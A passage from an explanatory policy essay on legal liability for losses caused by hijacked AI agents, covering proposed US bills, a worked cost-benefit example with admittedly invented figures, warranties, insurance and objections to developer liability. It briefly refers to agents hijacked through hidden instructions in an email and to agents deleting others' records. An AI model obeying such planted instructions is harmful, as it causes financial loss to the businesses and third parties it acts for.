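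Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm from their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. A warehouse owner whose records were deleted by someone else's agent is clearly a third party, but a retailer that chose the agent and profited from it has a weaker claim to be one.

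Older proposals, none of which is law, would help the retailer more directly. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. A deployer facing a lawsuit could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, and separately addresses unconscionable limits on liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would also allow claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty.

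### The gap for model developers

The legal rules therefore leave a gap for model developers, the parties against whom the retailer might most want to claim. Rossini described this gap in *Just Security* on 2 December. Weil (2026) had made a similar argument in the same publication in October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, and proposed three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems.

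In the $500,000 case, several limits on liability protect the developer. It may have no contract with the retailer, and American courts may reject a claim for financial loss alone. The new European directive also excludes the retailer. Even if a court heard the claim, it might not find causation if a precaution would only have halved the risk. Each limit has a reasonable purpose, such as sparing companies from unlimited claims by strangers. But together they could mean that a developer pays nothing even when its model's weakness was a major cause of the harm.

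The gap can be wider when nobody meant any harm. Weil told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible for an agent's action even if a person who did the same would be committing a crime. That may be true of some cases under the hacking statute, but the claim is too broad, because negligence doesn't require intent. The Institute for Law & AI made a more modest claim about deliberate misuse in a letter to US senators, saying that existing law will deter too little of it and may penalise the wrong people. The retailer would be one of those people if it had to pay for all the harm caused by a weakness it could neither see nor fix.

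### Who would take the cheaper precaution

Liability also affects what companies do before anything goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 similar retailers use agents built on the same model, and each has a 10% chance a year of losing $500,000 to a hijacker, an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A retailer could halve its expected loss by paying staff $30,000 a year to watch refunds as they happen. The developer could halve it for every retailer by spending $1 million a year on training and testing, or $1,000 per retailer. These figures are invented, but the developer's advantage is realistic because it only has to fix the weakness once.

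| Who acts | Cost of precaution per retailer | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The retailer | $30,000 | $25,000 | $55,000 |
| The model developer | $1,000 | $25,000 | $26,000 |

If deployers bear the whole loss, a sensible retailer does nothing, because it would spend $30,000 to save $25,000. The developer could save all 1,000 retailers a total of $25 million a year by spending $1 million, but it also does nothing, because the savings would go to the retailers.

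Negligence law should in theory correct this. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it prevented. Under that test, the retailer was right not to hire the staff, and the developer was careless not to improve the model. But a court may never apply the test to the retailer's claim, because of the economic loss rule and because it is hard to prove that a precaution that halves the risk would have prevented this particular loss.

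The developer's precaution saves $25 million, so it would pay for itself if the developer were liable for more than 4% of the losses. A rule that shifted even a tenth of the losses to the developer would be enough to change its behaviour, if courts applied it reliably.

### When contracts or insurance would correct this

The companies could also solve the problem themselves. Each retailer would gain $25,000 a year from a model that was half as easy to hijack, so it should be willing to pay $1,000 more for one. The retailers don't need to organise, because an agent supplier with 400 of them as customers could pay the developer's entire $1 million and still leave them $9 million better off together.

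This works only if buyers can tell a hardened model from an ordinary one. Otherwise, a developer could skip the work, make the same claims and charge less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found few published safety results to compare. A warranty would be more convincing than a test report. If a developer promised to cover 5% of hijacking losses, the precaution would cost it $1 million and save it $1.25 million a year, so customers could trust it to do the work.

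Developers often have enough bargaining power to shift liability onto other companies by contract. The Future of Life Institute complains that they do this to smaller companies that can't test or fix the model, and its product liability bill would void such terms. That would protect a small retailer, but it would also prevent a large supplier with good insurance from accepting the risk in return for a lower price.

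Insurance could have a similar effect to a warranty. An insurer that covered all 1,000 retailers would expect to pay $50 million a year, and would have good reason to test models and charge less for safer ones. It would see about 100 claims a year, so it could notice that one model version failed unusually often, which no single retailer could. But insurers first need enough data to set prices. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that unpredictable failures make foreseeability and causation hard to establish. An insurer might also exclude weaknesses that retailers share, or demand a very high premium to cover them, because claims would total $500 million if the same email worked against every retailer on the same day.

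Britain's rules on self-driving cars could be a model for using insurance to compensate outsiders. The think tank interface points to the Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts responsibility from the person in the car towards the companies behind it once the car is sufficiently autonomous. Under an earlier British law, the car's insurer pays the victim first and then claims against whoever was at fault. If deployers had to carry similar insurance for agents, a warehouse owner who lost records could be paid without having to work out which company's software had failed. Compulsory insurance makes sense for a car that can kill someone, but for an agent that can lose at most $45,000 a day, it might cost more than it saved.

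### The case against developer liability

Developers object that they don't know how customers use their models. The same model might summarise complaints at one shop and hold an unrestricted payment key at another. A developer liable for harm at both would probably charge both for the risk, so the careful shop would subsidise the careless one. This objection is stronger for failures that depend on one deployer's tools or refund policy than for failures to resist hidden instructions. Such resistance is useful in almost every agent, and a developer can improve it without knowing how a particular shop uses the model.

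Openly released models are a harder case. Their developers may earn nothing from a retailer that downloads one, can't see what it does with the model, and can't make it install a safer version. Broad liability might lead them to stop releasing models, and retailers would then lose a cheap option that keeps customers' data on their own computers. The new EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for the result. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an internet forum, proposes going further by making whoever runs a model liable without fault. Both approaches keep a solvent company responsible for a retailer's agent, but neither would recover much from a fraudster running an agent at home.

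*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) sets out and replies to the concerns of the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who fears that liability rules that vary between states would hold back innovation and hurt small developers. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is also sceptical, but concedes that advocates who expect liability to start a "race to the top" on safety have a point. A national rule could remove the variation between states, but large developers would still have an advantage because they can absorb a $400,000 judgment that a start-up might not survive.

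Developer liability could also make deployers careless. Suppose a $45,000 daily ceiling on refunds costs the retailer $5,000 a year and cuts its expected loss from $50,000 to $4,500. The ceiling is then a much better investment than the staff who watch refunds. A retailer that bears its own losses will set one, but it would have no financial reason to if the developer had to repay everything. Courts can reduce this problem by cutting the compensation of a retailer that took no sensible precautions, as comparative fault rules already allow.

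Ceilings also weaken the case for making developers pay. If all 1,000 retailers had one, the developer's $1 million of work would prevent only $2.25 million in losses a year, so it would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least about 44% of the losses. An equal split would still give both sides a reason to act. Each retailer would save $22,750 a year by spending $5,000 on a ceiling, and the developer would save $1.125 million a year by spending $1 million.
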